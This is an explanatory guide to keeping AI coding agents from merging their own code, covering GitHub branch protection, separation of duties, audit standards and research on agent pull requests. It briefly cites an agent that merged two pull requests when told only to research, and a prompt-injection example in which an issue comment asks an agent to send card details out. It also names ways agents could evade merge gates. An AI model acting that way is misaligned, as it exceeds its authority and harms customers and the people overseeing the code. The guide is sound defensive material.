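# Keeping the merge of AI-written code with a parent process or a human reviewer

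## How a change reaches the main branch, and who can merge it

Programmers write software as source code, text files that computers translate into something they can run. A team keeps those files in a repository, a shared project folder that also stores each file's history, usually using Git, an open-source program that tracks changes in text files. Many teams host their Git repositories on GitHub, a Microsoft service that adds discussion, permissions and automated testing. The main branch is the canonical version of the code, and the team builds its releases from it. Merging a change means applying it to that branch, after which everyone else's work builds on it.

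An AI agent can now write such a change. A language model picks an action, such as searching the files, editing one or running a test, and uses the result to pick the next. According to AI Engineer's *AI Coding Agents*, an explainer from a conference organiser, this differs from an ordinary script because the model selects the next step. The agent that writes a change is the executing agent, and the person, script or other agent that merges it is the integrator. Git does not require the two to be different parties, so a team has to choose whether to separate the roles.

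### One bug fix, from the brief to the live service

For example, an online shop might charge for delivery twice when a customer corrects the address at checkout. The fix is 40 lines of code, 25 to correct the calculation and 15 to test it.

A developer writes the brief as an issue, an entry in the repository's list of tasks and questions. A usable brief covers what should change (one delivery charge per order) and what must stay the same (an order with a single address costs what it did before), and it can also set limits. AI Engineer treats inspecting files, editing them, running code, publishing a proposal, merging and deploying as separate permissions, so a team can grant one without granting the next.

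The executing agent makes a branch, a parallel version of the repository where it can work without touching the main branch. It edits the files and saves the work in two commits. A commit is a recorded change to one or more files, with an author, a time, usually a short message, and a unique 40-character ID that identifies one exact version of the code. The agent then pushes (sends) the commits to the copy of the repository on GitHub. There, anyone with access can view the diff, which marks the lines added and removed between two commits. A person can read the diff for the delivery bug in a few minutes.

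Next the agent opens a pull request (GitLab calls it a "merge request"), which is a proposal to merge one branch into another. GitHub's *Pull requests* describes a page with tabs for the discussion, commits, test results and diff, plus a merge status that lists the requirements not yet met. The agent can open the pull request as a draft, which nobody can merge until someone marks it as ready. Commercial products already automate the steps up to this point. GitHub's *Application card* describes how the Copilot cloud agent, a coding agent that runs in a temporary online environment, takes a task from an issue, creates the branch, writes the change and opens the pull request.

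The latest commit on the pull request is its head revision, the version that would enter the main branch if somebody merged now. Each push changes the head revision, so a reviewer who read the diff before the agent's latest push has not reviewed the version that would be merged. GitHub keeps a pointer to the head revision and, if the two branches do not conflict, a simulated merge of the pull request into its target branch. According to GitHub's *About pull requests*, the simulated merge updates whenever either branch changes.

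A push usually also starts automated tests, each of which reports its result as a check. An administrator can make a check required, so that the pull request cannot merge until the check passes. GitHub's *Troubleshooting required status checks* specifies that it must pass on the latest commit. For the bug fix, the required check runs the shop's existing tests and the agent's new one. A pass does not prove that the fix is correct. According to GitHub's *Status checks*, a skipped job reports success and does not block the merge, even if the check is required, and anyone with write permission can set the state of any check. The agent also wrote the new test, so if it misunderstood the delivery rules, the test may repeat the misunderstanding.

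Anyone who can read the repository can review a proposed change. The reviewer examines it and gives one of three verdicts, which GitHub's *Pull request reviews* lists as comment, approve and request changes. An approval records an account's statement that a given revision may enter the main branch. If a team requires approvals, the required number must come from people with write or admin permission, according to GitHub's *Approving a pull request with required reviews*.

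Somebody then merges the change with a click, a typed command or a request from a program. The conditions that a change must meet first make up the merge gate, and a team has to set them up. By default, anyone with push access can merge a pull request at any time unless the branches conflict (for example, because two people changed the same line), according to an older edition of GitHub's *Merging a pull request* for self-hosted servers. Once a pull request is up to date and has passed its required checks, someone can also merge it on their own computer, instead of using the button on the website, and push the result to the protected branch. GitHub notes that no checks need to run on the merge commit itself.

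At this point customers still pay for delivery twice. The fix reaches them when the team deploys it, that is, when it starts running the new version on the shop's servers. Some teams deploy once a week, after a final check. Others have a script that deploys the main branch after every merge, so merging a change in effect releases it. Anyone judging a merge gate should find out early how the team deploys.

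### Writing, examining, deciding and merging

"She merged the agent's fix" can mean that she read the diff, decided to accept it, or only clicked the button. These are separate acts, and writing the change is a fourth. Writing produces commits, and examining them produces information such as test results and a reviewer's objections. Deciding means accepting the change, whether or not the decision is based on that information, and executing the merge is a mechanical step.

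In the delivery bug, a different party could perform each act. For example, a review agent (an AI agent that examines a change it did not write) might comment on the diff. The shop's lead engineer might then read the comments and write "fine, put it in" in the team chat, and a colleague might add a pull request label that triggers a merge script.

| Act | Party | What the platform records |
|---|---|---|
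| Writing the change | Executing agent | Commits from the agent's account |
| Examining it | Test run and review agent | A check result and a review comment |
| Deciding to accept it | Lead engineer | Nothing from her, only a colleague's label |
| Executing the merge | Script | A merge by the script's account |

The platform records accounts and events, so a person's decision appears only if they record it as an event, for instance by submitting an approval. This limit affected *Collaborator or Assistant?* (Chung and Hassan, 2026), which reconstructed the histories of 29,585 pull requests from projects that used five AI coding tools, mostly in mid-2025. An automated account had executed the merge in 54 of them. In 33 of those, a person had completed a review beforehand, so the bot had probably just carried out a human decision. The other 21 had no recorded review, and the logs look the same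 whether someone had configured automatic merging months earlier, someone had waived a rule once, or an agent had decided alone.

The opposite error, counting an agent as a person, is harder to catch. Chung and Hassan sorted accounts by GitHub's account type and by words in the login name, such as "bot" or "copilot", and counted the rest as human. An agent using its owner's credentials would therefore be counted as human. They compared their labels with the account type and found few mismatches (0.36%), but that check would miss such an agent because its account type would also be a person's.

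The name GitHub shows for a merge can depend on the kind of access token the merging script holds. The script could merge the bug fix on behalf of the lead engineer, which GitHub would show as the engineer's act via that application, or as an independent bot under its own name. GitHub attributes the work of a scheduled Copilot task to whoever created the schedule, even if that person is away when it runs. Until June 2026, automatic release notes credited Copilot alone for the pull requests it opened, leaving out the developer who had asked for them. The notes now credit that developer too, according to GitHub's *Generated release notes credit you for Copilot pull requests* (2026).

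Even a proper approval is weak evidence that the reviewer examined the code. It shows that an account accepted a revision, and Chung and Hassan point out that a thirty-second approval and a thorough review look identical in the event log. GitHub's own review agent, Copilot, now assesses in each review whether the pull request is ready to approve, but by default that assessment alone does not count towards the merge requirements. According to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), administrators can also let Copilot approve pull requests.

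The decision may also come long before the change. If the lead engineer wrote a rule in March that any fix under 50 lines merges once its tests pass, she accepted the delivery fix without knowing about it. Chung and Hassan distinguish endorsement, the clear acceptance of a particular pull request, from accountability, the responsibility for the code once it is merged. By these definitions, a team may be accountable for code that nobody endorsed.

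### Three arrangements, and some mixtures

In the simplest arrangement, the executing agent merges its own work. It needs an account with write access to the main branch, and the branch must have either no gate or one the agent can satisfy alone. The agent repairs the delivery charge, runs the tests, merges, and reports that it has finished. The tests check the change, but no other agent or person reads the diff before the merge. Whoever set this up has in practice agreed in advance to accept any change that passes. Vendors do let agents take part in merging. GitHub's *Managing issues and pull requests* lists a function called Agent Merge under its instructions for merging from the Copilot desktop app. The name alone does not show who decides to merge, or whether the merging agent also wrote the change.

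Alternatively, a parent process (or orchestrator) can do the merge. This is the program or agent that starts the executing agents, collects their output and integrates it. The bug-fixing agent stops once its branch is finished. The parent process then runs the tests itself, compares the diff with the brief, and either merges the branch or sends the work back with an explanation of what is wrong. The executing agent's account therefore doesn't need permission to change the main branch. If the parent process is a plain script, it applies conditions that a person wrote, the same way every time. An agent in that role can use judgement, which helps with unusual cases, but a confident, wrong summary from the executing agent might sway it. A parent process is most useful when several agents work at once. AI Engineer describes a large code migration with the coding agent OpenHands in which the workers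 start from an integration branch, an intermediate branch that collects the pieces, and submit their reviewed changes there.

A person can also do the merging, and the Copilot cloud agent is built to work this way. According to GitHub's documentation, the agent can push to only one branch and cannot mark its own pull request as ready, approve it or merge it. If the repository requires approvals, an approval from the developer who asked for the fix doesn't count, and GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* tells that developer to find another reviewer. This stops developers from getting around the rule against approving their own work by having an agent write it. If the repository doesn't require approvals, the same developer can request the fix and merge it alone.

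Mixed forms are common. Saying that a team keeps "a human in the loop" explains little unless the reader knows which of the four acts the human performs.

- A person approves and the platform merges: with auto-merge, which GitHub's *Automatically merging a pull request* describes, someone with write permission switches the function on for one pull request, and the merge follows once the required reviews and checks have passed.
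- A person decides and tells the executing agent to merge, so that the agent only carries out the last act.
- A review agent approves and a person merges.
- A parent process merges the work of several agents into an integration branch, and a person merges that branch into the main branch.
- A person approves, and a merge queue tests the change together with those ahead of it before merging.
- A rule lets corrections to the documentation merge without a person and holds everything else for one.

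### What a merge gate governs

A merge gate controls what enters a named branch, and on GitHub it is enforced through branch protection settings. GitHub says these settings block deleting the branch, overwriting its history, and merging without the required checks or reviews. If a required check or review is missing, GitHub blocks the merge even when the agent reports that its bug fix is finished and correct, provided that the agent's account cannot change the settings or supply the missing approval itself. A wrong fix can still be merged if it passes the tests and a reviewer approves it carelessly.

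The gate also doesn't control what the agent does while it works. To reproduce the double charge, the agent runs the shop's test scripts. If the machine holds live credentials for the payment provider, those scripts may charge real cards before there is any diff to review. AI Engineer warns that tests and repository scripts can contact outside services with whatever credentials they find, and recommends test environments without production secrets. Similarly, if an agent reads a password and sends it to a stranger's server, the damage is done whether or not anyone merges its branch, so GitHub addresses that risk separately, with a firewall that restricts the cloud agent's internet access.

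Opening or updating a pull request can trigger automated scripts. GitHub Actions, the platform's automation service, runs these scripts, called workflows, in response to events such as a push, and they can have access to secrets. An agent's branch may contain changes to the workflow files themselves. By default, therefore, no workflow runs on Copilot's changes until a person with write access clicks a button to allow it, and GitHub advises that person to check edits to the workflow directory especially carefully. Administrators can turn off this approval step, but the agent's code then runs before anyone has read it, even if the team still has strict rules for merging.

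Code can also reach customers without passing through the main branch. If the executing agent's account can deploy from its own branch, or log in to the live server and edit the file there, it can put the 40 lines into service without passing the merge gate. Reverting a change later may not undo all of its effects. GitHub can open a new pull request that removes the bug fix from the main branch, but if the faulty version overcharged customers for a day, the shop still owes them refunds.

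## Decide whether to separate writing from merging

A team that decides whether its executing agent may merge is deciding whether to apply separation of duties to software. Under this principle, no single party can both make a change and put it into effect. Banks and accountants used it long before AI agents wrote code. For example, a clerk who enters a payment cannot also release it, because otherwise one dishonest or careless person could send money anywhere.

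### Two keys, held by different parties

Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* describes separation of privilege, the design principle that a lock with two keys is more robust than a lock with one. A bank's safe-deposit box works this way. When different programs, organisations or people hold the keys, "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust is sufficient" to get past the lock. For a merge, one key is the ability to write the change and the other is the ability to put it into the main branch. An accident would be an agent misunderstanding its brief, and a deception would be an agent following an instruction planted by an outsider.

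Saltzer and Schroeder explicitly allow a program to hold a key, so a parent process can hold the second one. But two keys give no protection if the agent holds both. This happens when an agent works through a developer's account that can also approve changes. In *Who Approved This?*, Manji (2026) describes finding this problem at his own startup.

Twelve years later, David Clark and David Wilson brought the accountants' version of the principle into computer security. In their model, users can change important data, such as account balances, only through approved programs, and anyone who can certify one of these programs as sound may not run it. Otherwise someone could certify a program that pays him and then run it. Applied literally to code, this rule would stop a reviewer from merging a change she has just approved. That is stricter than most teams need, since they want to keep the writer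 from merging, not the reviewer.

Clark and Wilson had an administrator work out by hand who could do what, so in practice roles were fixed. Nash and Poland described a dynamic policy from commercial practice that the security mechanisms of the time could not enforce on their own. Under dynamic separation, a person can prepare one payment and release another, but can't do both for the same payment. Pull request reviews usually work like this, with developers approving each other's changes but not their own.

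The dynamic version is weaker for agents than for people, because two copies of the same model could merge each other's branches without breaking the rule, yet would tend to make the same mistakes. Clark and Wilson also suggested picking people at random for a step, so that anyone planning a fraud couldn't count on being paired with an accomplice. Random selection wouldn't help with identical agents either. A fixed rule that accounts used by executing agents never merge is cruder but easier to check.

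### What auditors and a supply-chain standard require

Some teams have less choice, because a customer or an auditor expects some form of separation. A company that stores other firms' data often needs a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountant assesses its controls. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants publishes the criteria, and CC8.1 covers changes. G5 Cybersecurity's *COSO* reproduces this criterion, under which the company "authorizes, designs, develops or acquires, configures, documents, tests, approves, and implements changes" to meet its objectives. The wording includes approval but doesn't specify who approves or how many people must, and Manji, whose company was preparing for such an audit, notes that it doesn't prescribe two-person review.

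The guidance on applying CC8.1 goes further than the criterion itself. AICPA's *Trust Services Criteria* (2020) explains that applying the criteria requires judgement, and supplies "points of focus" to help. AICPA revised these points in October 2022. According to *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports*, by the audit firm Wolf & Company, the revised points call for segregation of duties, so that nobody can approve or test their own work. Wolf & Company calls such additions new control requirements, but EY (2022) points out that the criteria themselves did not change. A company whose agents merge their own work therefore doesn't automatically fail CC8.1, but it does have to persuade the auditor that something else authorises and tests those changes. The auditor may not accept that the agent ran the tests as sufficient evidence.

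SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a public specification for protecting software against tampering, and it is much more specific. Version 1.2, which SLSA (2025) announced in November of that year, added a track for how teams write, review and manage source code. SLSA's *Source* defines four levels:

| Level | Main requirement |
|---|---|
| 1 | Keep the code under version control |
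| 2 | Preserve the history and record how each revision came about |
| 3 | Enforce the organisation's own technical controls on chosen branches |
| 4 | Have two trusted persons agree to every change in a protected branch |

A "trusted person" is a human the organisation has authorised to propose and approve changes. Level 4 requires either that one trusted person uploads the change and another reviews it, or that two trusted persons review it. If a developer uploads an agent's change as her own proposal, she counts as one trusted person and needs one other to review it. If the agent opens the pull request from its own account, the agent doesn't count, so two trusted persons have to review it. A parent process that merges without human review can't reach Level 4, however good its tests are.

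The agreement must cover the final revision and applies only to a specific repository and branch. Code that two people reviewed on an integration branch generally needs another review before it enters the main branch, although SLSA allows well-understood automatic merges, such as creating a release branch.

An organisation can exempt a "trusted robot", meaning automation that acts in explicitly defined contexts and whose identity and code no single person can influence. The examples are bots that move code between repositories and Dependabot, a GitHub service that proposes updates to the outside code a project uses. A coding agent fits this definition badly because a single developer's brief determines what it writes, even if no single developer can alter its program. Level 4 exists to stop one person from changing the software on their own.

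Someone who works alone cannot reach Level 4 but can still keep the agent from merging. For a team with no auditor to satisfy, whether separating writing from merging is worth doing depends on what it achieves.

### Catching what the writer missed

An agent that runs the tests before it finishes has already caught some of its own errors, so a second check is useful only if it finds something else. *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, comes close to measuring how much is left to find. METR used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from open-source projects with an automated grader that runs tests on each proposed fix. METR then paid four maintainers, the people who decide what enters a project, to review AI-written fixes as they would any other pull request.

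The maintainers came from three of the benchmark's projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) and reviewed 296 pull requests written by five AI models. Of these, 265 had passed the grader and 31 had failed. METR included the failures to see whether the grader was rejecting good work. The maintainers also reviewed 47 fixes that people had written and the projects had merged, and they did not know whether a person or a model had written each submission.

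The maintainers accepted only 68% of the fixes written by humans. METR therefore reports results as a share of that baseline, so a model whose fixes they accepted 34% of the time scores 50%. On this scale, the maintainers' acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below the grader's pass rate. They would not have merged about half of the fixes that had passed the tests. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points.

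Some refusals were about code quality, such as verbose code or ignoring the project's conventions. In more serious cases, the fix did not solve the problem, or solved it but broke something else. METR thinks better prompting could remove many quality complaints. It also notes that the agents had a single attempt with no feedback, which human developers rarely face. The newest model in the study was Claude 4.5 Sonnet, from 2025, so current models may do better.

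A second check is also noisy. Maintainers approved only 68% of the human-written fixes that their own projects had already accepted. They were working without the usual automated tests, and they rated about 85% of these fixes as at least 80% of the way to being mergeable, so many of the refusals probably concerned final details. Tests can also reject good fixes. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* warns that a project's tests can be too strict because developers wrote them to validate one particular change. However, METR checked 27 issues for valid fixes that the grader had rejected, and found such a fix in only one issue.

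METR's study shows that passing tests are a poor substitute for a maintainer's judgement, so an agent that merges whenever the tests pass will merge many changes that a maintainer would have sent back. The study did not directly test separation, because it did not compare agents that merge their own work with agents that can't.

Submitters still often merge their own pull requests. In *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful*, Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026) compared 33,596 pull requests from AI agents with 6,618 from people. Of the pull requests that were merged, the submitter had merged 77.5% of the agent ones and 57.6% of the human ones. The submitter is the account that opened the pull request, and most of these accounts probably belonged to developers, since Chung and Hassan found that automated accounts made only 54 merges in a similar collection. Typically, then, a developer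 likely asks an agent for a change and merges it without consulting a colleague. Yoshioka and colleagues suggest that projects using agents enforce third-party approval, because self-merging may limit independent oversight. Their data are correlational and don't show that the self-merged changes were worse.

### Why independence matters as much as the number of checks

In an invented example, agents write 100 changes, 10 of which contain a defect. The agents check their own work and repair 6 of the 10. If the team then adds a second check, its value depends on the share of the remaining 4 that it catches. That share can be very different from the share it would have caught of the original 10.

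Suppose two reviewers would each find 6 of the original 10 defects if they saw all of them. The first is an engineer who works from the brief and her own knowledge of the shop, and whether she spots a defect doesn't depend on whether the agent spotted it. She catches 60% of the remaining 4 defects, or 2.4, and leaves 1.6. The second is another copy of the agent's model, and it reads the agent's explanation first. It would have found mostly the same defects as the agent, so 5.2 of its 6 are already gone and only 0.8 are among the 4 that remain. It therefore catches 20% of the remaining defects and leaves 3.2. The team would not have seen this difference if it had tested both reviewers on the original 10.

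| Check added after the agent's own | Share caught of the defects still present | Defects left per 100 changes |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 4 |
| One with the writer's blind spots | 20% | 3.2 |
| Two with the writer's blind spots | 20% each | 2.6 |
| Four with the writer's blind spots | 20% each | 1.6 |
| One independent check | 60% | 1.6 |

It takes four of the weaker checks to match the independent one, assuming that each finds a fresh 20% of whatever is left. Copies of one model would tend to miss the same things, so in practice it probably takes more than four. Independence matters as much as the number of checks. Before adding a check, a team should ask what the new checker would know or notice that the writer did not.

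A second check also covers the 96 sound changes. If the engineer wrongly sends back 10% of them, the team handles almost 10 needless returns to catch 2.4 defects.

A check is more independent if the checker reads the original brief before the agent's summary, uses tests that the agent didn't write, or runs on a different model. Sharing context helps when the agent is writing code. The Linux kernel's guidance for contributors, *AI Coding Assistants*, recommends writing a fix in the same session that found the bug, because the model still has its reasoning available and generally produces a better fix. But in a check, the same context would carry over whatever the agent misunderstood the first time.

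### Who sees the combined change

While one agent fixes the shop's double delivery charge, another might be adding an option to split an order between two addresses. The first agent is told to charge for delivery once per order, but the second relies on the old calculation to charge for each address. They edit different files, so Git reports no conflict, and each branch passes its own tests. After both merges, every customer who splits an order gets the second delivery free.

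An integrator that has both briefs can notice this fault, while an executing agent that has only its own would notice it only by luck. But the integrator may not need to be a separate party, because an agent can read the whole repository, including anything merged while it was working. A test of the two changes together would also catch the fault, whoever merges, if somebody thought to write one for split orders. So this is largely an argument for testing the changes together.

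A test can't decide whether the shop wants to charge for delivery twice when an order has two addresses, and neither brief contains the answer. A parent process that wrote both briefs may know, and otherwise it can ask a person. But an integrator that handles twenty branches and reads only a summary of each may understand a change less well than the agent that wrote it. An integrator also has little to combine when a single agent works on one change at a time.

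### Limiting the damage from a bad instruction

Executing agents read a lot of text that their operators did not write, including issues, code comments and web pages. An attacker can plant instructions there, which is known as prompt injection. For example, a comment on the delivery issue might ask for every order's card details to be sent to an outside address "for debugging". If the agent follows that instruction and can merge, and the team deploys after every merge, the code could be live within minutes. If the agent can't merge, the code stays in a pull request that someone can still refuse.

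The same applies when nobody is hostile. An agent told to remove old discount codes might also remove some that customers still use. Under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege, every program should have only the permissions its job requires, mainly because this limits the damage from an accident or error. An executing agent's job is to produce a branch, which doesn't require permission to merge.

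Separating writing from merging doesn't limit what the agent does before the merge, and it may also fail if the integrator reads the planted text that deceived the writer. A parent agent could find that text when it looks up the issue, and a review agent could find it in the diff's comments, so the same text could get hostile code both written and merged. A plain script won't follow instructions in planted text, but it will merge hostile code that meets its conditions.

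Even so, this reason depends less than the others on the quality of the second check. Withholding a permission takes almost no effort, and an attacker who has fooled the writer still has to get past the second check. This reason alone would probably justify separation for a team that deploys automatically from its main branch.

### Having a person answer for the code

Contributors to the Linux kernel add a "Signed-off-by" line with their name to each patch (a proposed change) to certify the Developer Certificate of Origin, which states that they have the right to submit the code under the project's licence. The kernel documentation forbids AI agents from adding this line, on the grounds that only humans can legally certify the statement. The person who submits the patch must review all the AI-generated code, ensure it complies with the licence, sign off personally and take full responsibility.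 An assistant that finds and fixes a bug must leave the result for that person to review and never send anything itself.

An earlier version of the Linux kernel documentation also specified an "Assisted-by" line naming the AI tool and model version. With this line, a patch shows separately which tool helped write it and which person is responsible for it. According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), the rules grew out of the project's 2025 Maintainers Summit, where human accountability was treated as non-negotiable. Sasha Levin, a developer who had pushed for a written policy, promised to draft one but did not commit to enforcing it.

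A signature doesn't ensure that anyone has read the code, and the kernel's rule covers who submits a patch, not who merges it. A company could let its agents merge freely and name one engineer who answers for everything they do. She would then be responsible for changes she had no chance to refuse. That may be tolerable for corrections to a help page, but few engineers would want to accept it for payment code.

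If a team wants someone to answer for particular changes, that person needs the power to stop them from merging. A parent process can catch errors and withhold a merge, but it can't take responsibility in the sense the kernel developers mean. So the team needs a person to decide whether those changes merge, even if a script then carries out the merge.

### When to let the agent merge

Saltzer and Schroeder present their principles as warnings, not absolute rules. A design that breaks one needs careful review to make sure that the team has dealt with the risk or that the risk is unimportant, as it sometimes is.

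In the worked example, an engineer who spends 15 minutes on each of the 100 changes spends 25 hours and catches 2.4 defects, or a little over 10 hours per defect. If she spends the same time but only skims the agent's explanation and catches 20% of the defects, each one takes about 31 hours. These figures leave out the time that finished changes spend waiting for her, which some developers give as one reason to end human review. Ten hours is worth spending to avoid a day of overcharged customers, but not to avoid a crooked button that takes two minutes to fix. An automated check by a parent process costs much less per change, so it can be worthwhile for defects that would never justify a person's time, although somebody has to build and maintain it.

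Prototypes are the clearest exception. If the code has no customers, handles no real data and runs without live credentials, a defect wastes a few minutes of the developer's time. The same goes for throwaway branches, where an agent might try three versions of a checkout page and merge them into each other to see what works. SLSA lets an organisation set different controls for each branch, for example by protecting the main and release branches but not experimental ones.

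Changes that are simple to reverse can also do without a separate integrator, but it is easy to misjudge which ones those are. Reverting a new sentence on the help page undoes it completely, but reverting a change that deleted a column of customer addresses from the database doesn't bring the addresses back. Someone also has to notice the problem. A one-line rounding error in the tax calculation might run for six months before anyone spots it, even though it takes a minute to undo.

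Prototypes also often become products. When an organisation brings a branch under SLSA's controls, its claims apply only from that revision onwards. A team that let agents merge freely into a prototype should therefore treat the move to the main branch as one large change and review all of it. If that would take too long, rewriting the useful parts and putting them through normal review may be quicker.

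## Set identities, permissions and protected branches

A team that wants to stop its executing agents from merging code has to enforce this through accounts and platform settings, because written instructions are not enough. At Manji's startup, agents worked through a person's account, and one that was told only to research and report merged two pull requests.

The team first names the branches and events that the gate covers. It then gives its agents their own accounts, lists what each account may do, and makes the platform enforce the list. It should also check its GitHub plan before starting, because the free plan includes protected branches only for public repositories.

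### Name the branches and events

For the online shop, the gate has to cover the main branch and any other branch the shop builds releases from. An administrator can write a branch protection rule for one branch, for all branches, or for every branch whose name matches a pattern. GitHub's *About protected branches* gives the example of `*release*`, which matches any name containing "release". Only one rule can apply to a branch at a time, so overlapping patterns make it hard to predict which one applies. GitHub offers rulesets, a newer feature, as an alternative.

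A merge is only one way to change a branch. Branch protection blocks deletion and force pushes (which overwrite a branch's history) by default, but someone could still push a commit directly to the branch. Requiring reviews prevents this, because collaborators can then change the branch only through an approved pull request.

New branches are easier to overlook. If the shop's script deploys every branch with "release" in its name, an agent could create `release-fix` and get its code to customers without touching the main branch. The administrator can also restrict who may create branches with "release" in their names.

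Agents' working branches can usually stay unprotected. Manji considers it reasonable to let agents merge these branches into each other and to apply the gate only when the combined change reaches the main branch. The team should write that choice down, because GitHub won't withdraw an approval on an unprotected branch when the code changes, as it can on a protected one.

### Give the agents accounts of their own

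If an agent works through a developer's login, GitHub cannot apply different rules to the two. The agent can do whatever the developer can, including turning off branch protection if the developer is an administrator.

The usual solution is a GitHub App, which gives a program its own identity and permissions. One app per role is enough for most teams. Ten copies of the executing agent can share an app because they need the same permissions, but the team then needs another way to tell them apart. Manji proposes putting the agent's session ID in every review and merge message. He adds that the ID helps only if it is tied to a separate account, since otherwise it is just the agent's own claim.

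Creating the app doesn't guarantee that the agent uses it. The agent's tools may pick up a developer's login saved on the machine where the agent runs. Services built on Copilot's software development kit carry the same risk. They can now send requests to Copilot as an app instead of as a signed-in person, but according to IlSoftware.it's *GitHub Copilot apre agli agenti autonomi*, developers have to configure the service explicitly to use the app's credentials so that it doesn't automatically fall back on a person's. The safest place for an executing agent is therefore a machine or container that has never held a developer's login.

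### List what each account may do

Suppose five people work on the shop's software: the lead engineer, an operations engineer and three developers. They use three agent roles. Executing agents write changes, a review agent comments on them, and a parent process collects finished branches and merges them once they meet the gate's conditions.

| Account | Push code to | Open a pull request | Comment | Give an approval that counts | Merge into main | Change protection settings |
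|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead and operations engineers | Working branches | Yes | Yes | Yes, except on changes they opened or requested | Yes, through the gate | Yes |
| Three developers | Working branches | Yes | Yes | Yes, except on changes they opened or requested | Yes, through the gate | No |
| Executing agents | Their own branches | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Review agent | Nowhere | No | Yes | No | No | No |
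| Parent process | Integration branches | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, through the gate | No |

The parent process can merge changes but can't approve them, so it can carry out a decision to accept a change but can't make that decision. A team that also wants a person to do the merging can set the parent's merge cell to "No" and leave the rest of the table unchanged. The review agent doesn't need permission to write code, since it would soon be reviewing its own work if it could edit the branch.

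Two people can change the protection settings, so that one can cover for the other. Either could suspend the gate alone, so the team should agree in advance when that is acceptable and record each time it happens.

### Make GitHub enforce the list

A "No" in the table has little effect unless the platform blocks the action. For example, GitHub (2026) describes its approval step for agents that edit issues as "a workflow convenience, not a security control". An agent with permission to change issues can skip this step and apply its change directly. The merge gate needs settings that the agent's account cannot bypass.

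#### Who may merge

An administrator can restrict pushes to a protected branch to named people, teams and apps, and GitHub treats merging a pull request as a push to its target branch. The shop would list its five people and the parent process but not the executing agents. An executing agent then couldn't merge its delivery fix even after a person had approved it. The people and apps on the list still have to open a pull request and pass the required checks.

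GitHub always lets people and apps with admin permission push to a protected branch under this setting, and by default it exempts them from the branch's other restrictions too. The shop should therefore switch on "Do not allow bypassing the above settings", which applies the restrictions to administrators, and never give an agent admin permission. An agent with that permission could switch the setting off, merge, and switch it back on.

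#### Approval by someone other than the author

The basic setting requires a set number of approving reviews before a merge. GitHub doesn't let the account that opened a pull request approve it, so the setting prevents the simplest failure, in which the writer of a change also accepts it.

The setting compares only accounts. If a developer briefs an executing agent and the agent opens the pull request from its own app, GitHub records the app as the author, so the developer can approve the work she ordered without involving a second person. Giving agents their own accounts creates this gap, because a pull request from the developer's own account would have needed a colleague's approval.

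GitHub closes the gap for its own agent, as described below, but teams using other agents have to close it themselves. The simplest way is for the developer to open the pull request from her own account after the agent pushes its branch. The alternative is to require approval from two people, which takes more of the reviewers' time.

#### Dismissal of approvals when the change changes

Suppose a colleague approves the 40-line delivery fix at noon, and at one o'clock the agent pushes a commit that also rewrites the tax calculation. Unless the repository is configured otherwise, the noon approval still counts. The Open Source Security Foundation's guidance *Default Branch Should Require New Code Changes After Approval To Be Re-Approved* warns that an attacker could exploit this to add dangerous code just before the merge.

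With dismissal switched on, GitHub records the diff when a reviewer approves it and withdraws the approval if the diff later changes. Even if nobody pushes to the pull request, the diff can change when someone merges a related pull request into the main branch, and the reviewer then has to approve it again. GitHub's *Security enhancements to required approvals on pull requests* (2023) extended dismissal to cases where the merge base, the most recent commit the two branches share, changes and brings in new code.

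Dismissal also restricts merges that people make on their own computers. GitHub rejects such a merge unless its contents exactly match the merge GitHub would have generated, so nobody can add lines while combining the branches.

The drawback of dismissing approvals after new commits is that reviewers have to approve again. In less than three weeks, GitHub dismissed 106 approvals at Manji's startup, affecting 84 of 332 pull requests. In 29 of the 106 cases, the new commit only brought the branch up to date with main. An integrator can avoid some of these dismissals by updating each branch before asking for review.

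#### Approval of the latest push by someone else

Dismissing outdated approvals doesn't help if the wrong person gives the new one. A developer might add ten lines of her own to an agent's branch and then approve the pull request. She isn't the pull request's author, because the agent opened it, and her approval isn't out of date, because she gave it after her push. But nobody else has read her ten lines. The setting "Require approval of the most recent reviewable push" requires at least one approval from someone other than the last person to push.

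GitHub presents this setting as a compromise for pull requests with many reviewers, because older approvals can stay in place while one other person approves the latest version. If a team worries about someone adding unapproved code to an approved pull request, GitHub considers it safer to dismiss older approvals. A team with agents has reason to use both settings. Even with both, the compromise setting applies only to the latest push. If the agent pushes a small formatting fix after the developer's ten lines, the agent becomes the last pusher, and by the wording of the rule the developer's approval counts again.

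A team that merges through a separate tool should check that the tool applies the same rules. Mergify, a merge automation service, began adding a matching condition for the last-push setting only in June 2026, according to its *Merge protections honor GitHub's "require approval of most recent push"* (2026).

#### Objections and test results

Anyone with write permission can also dismiss a blocking review if the reviewer who requested changes isn't available. An executing agent with that permission could therefore dismiss a person's objection to its own work. The administrator can restrict dismissal to specific people, and the shop would name its two administrators.

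An agent might also try to avoid an objection by opening a second pull request from the same commit and getting that one approved. GitHub prevents the second pull request from merging while the first has a pending or rejected review. This protection applies only to the same commit, so a reviewer may still have to recognise a rejected change if the agent resubmits it with an added line.

Anyone with write permission can also mark a check as passed. The administrator can specify which app must report a required check, and GitHub then blocks the merge if the result came from any other account. That app must not be the executing agent's.

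### Why a separate account is not enough

These settings don't yet stop the three agent roles from approving pull requests, which the approvals column rules out. As Manji points out, the GitHub permission that lets an account open pull requests also lets it submit reviews, so an agent's app can't be allowed to do only the first. An executing agent can't approve its own pull request, but it could approve another agent's, and a parent process could approve the branches it is about to merge.

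So the rule that counts approvals has to exclude those from agents. A repository can contain a code owners file, which lists files or folders and who is responsible for them. An administrator can require a code owner's approval for any pull request that changes an owned file. If every code owner is a person, agents can still comment and click "approve", but their approvals don't satisfy the rule. Manji proposes this arrangement in a checklist for other teams, though his own team had not yet tested it.

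The file needs some care:

- GitHub requires a code owner's approval only for files that have an owner. The list should therefore start with a line that covers everything, such as `* @shop/engineers`, where the name refers to a team made up of the five people.
- The code owners file should itself have an owner. Otherwise an agent could propose adding its own account to the list, and another agent's approval might be enough to get the proposal merged.
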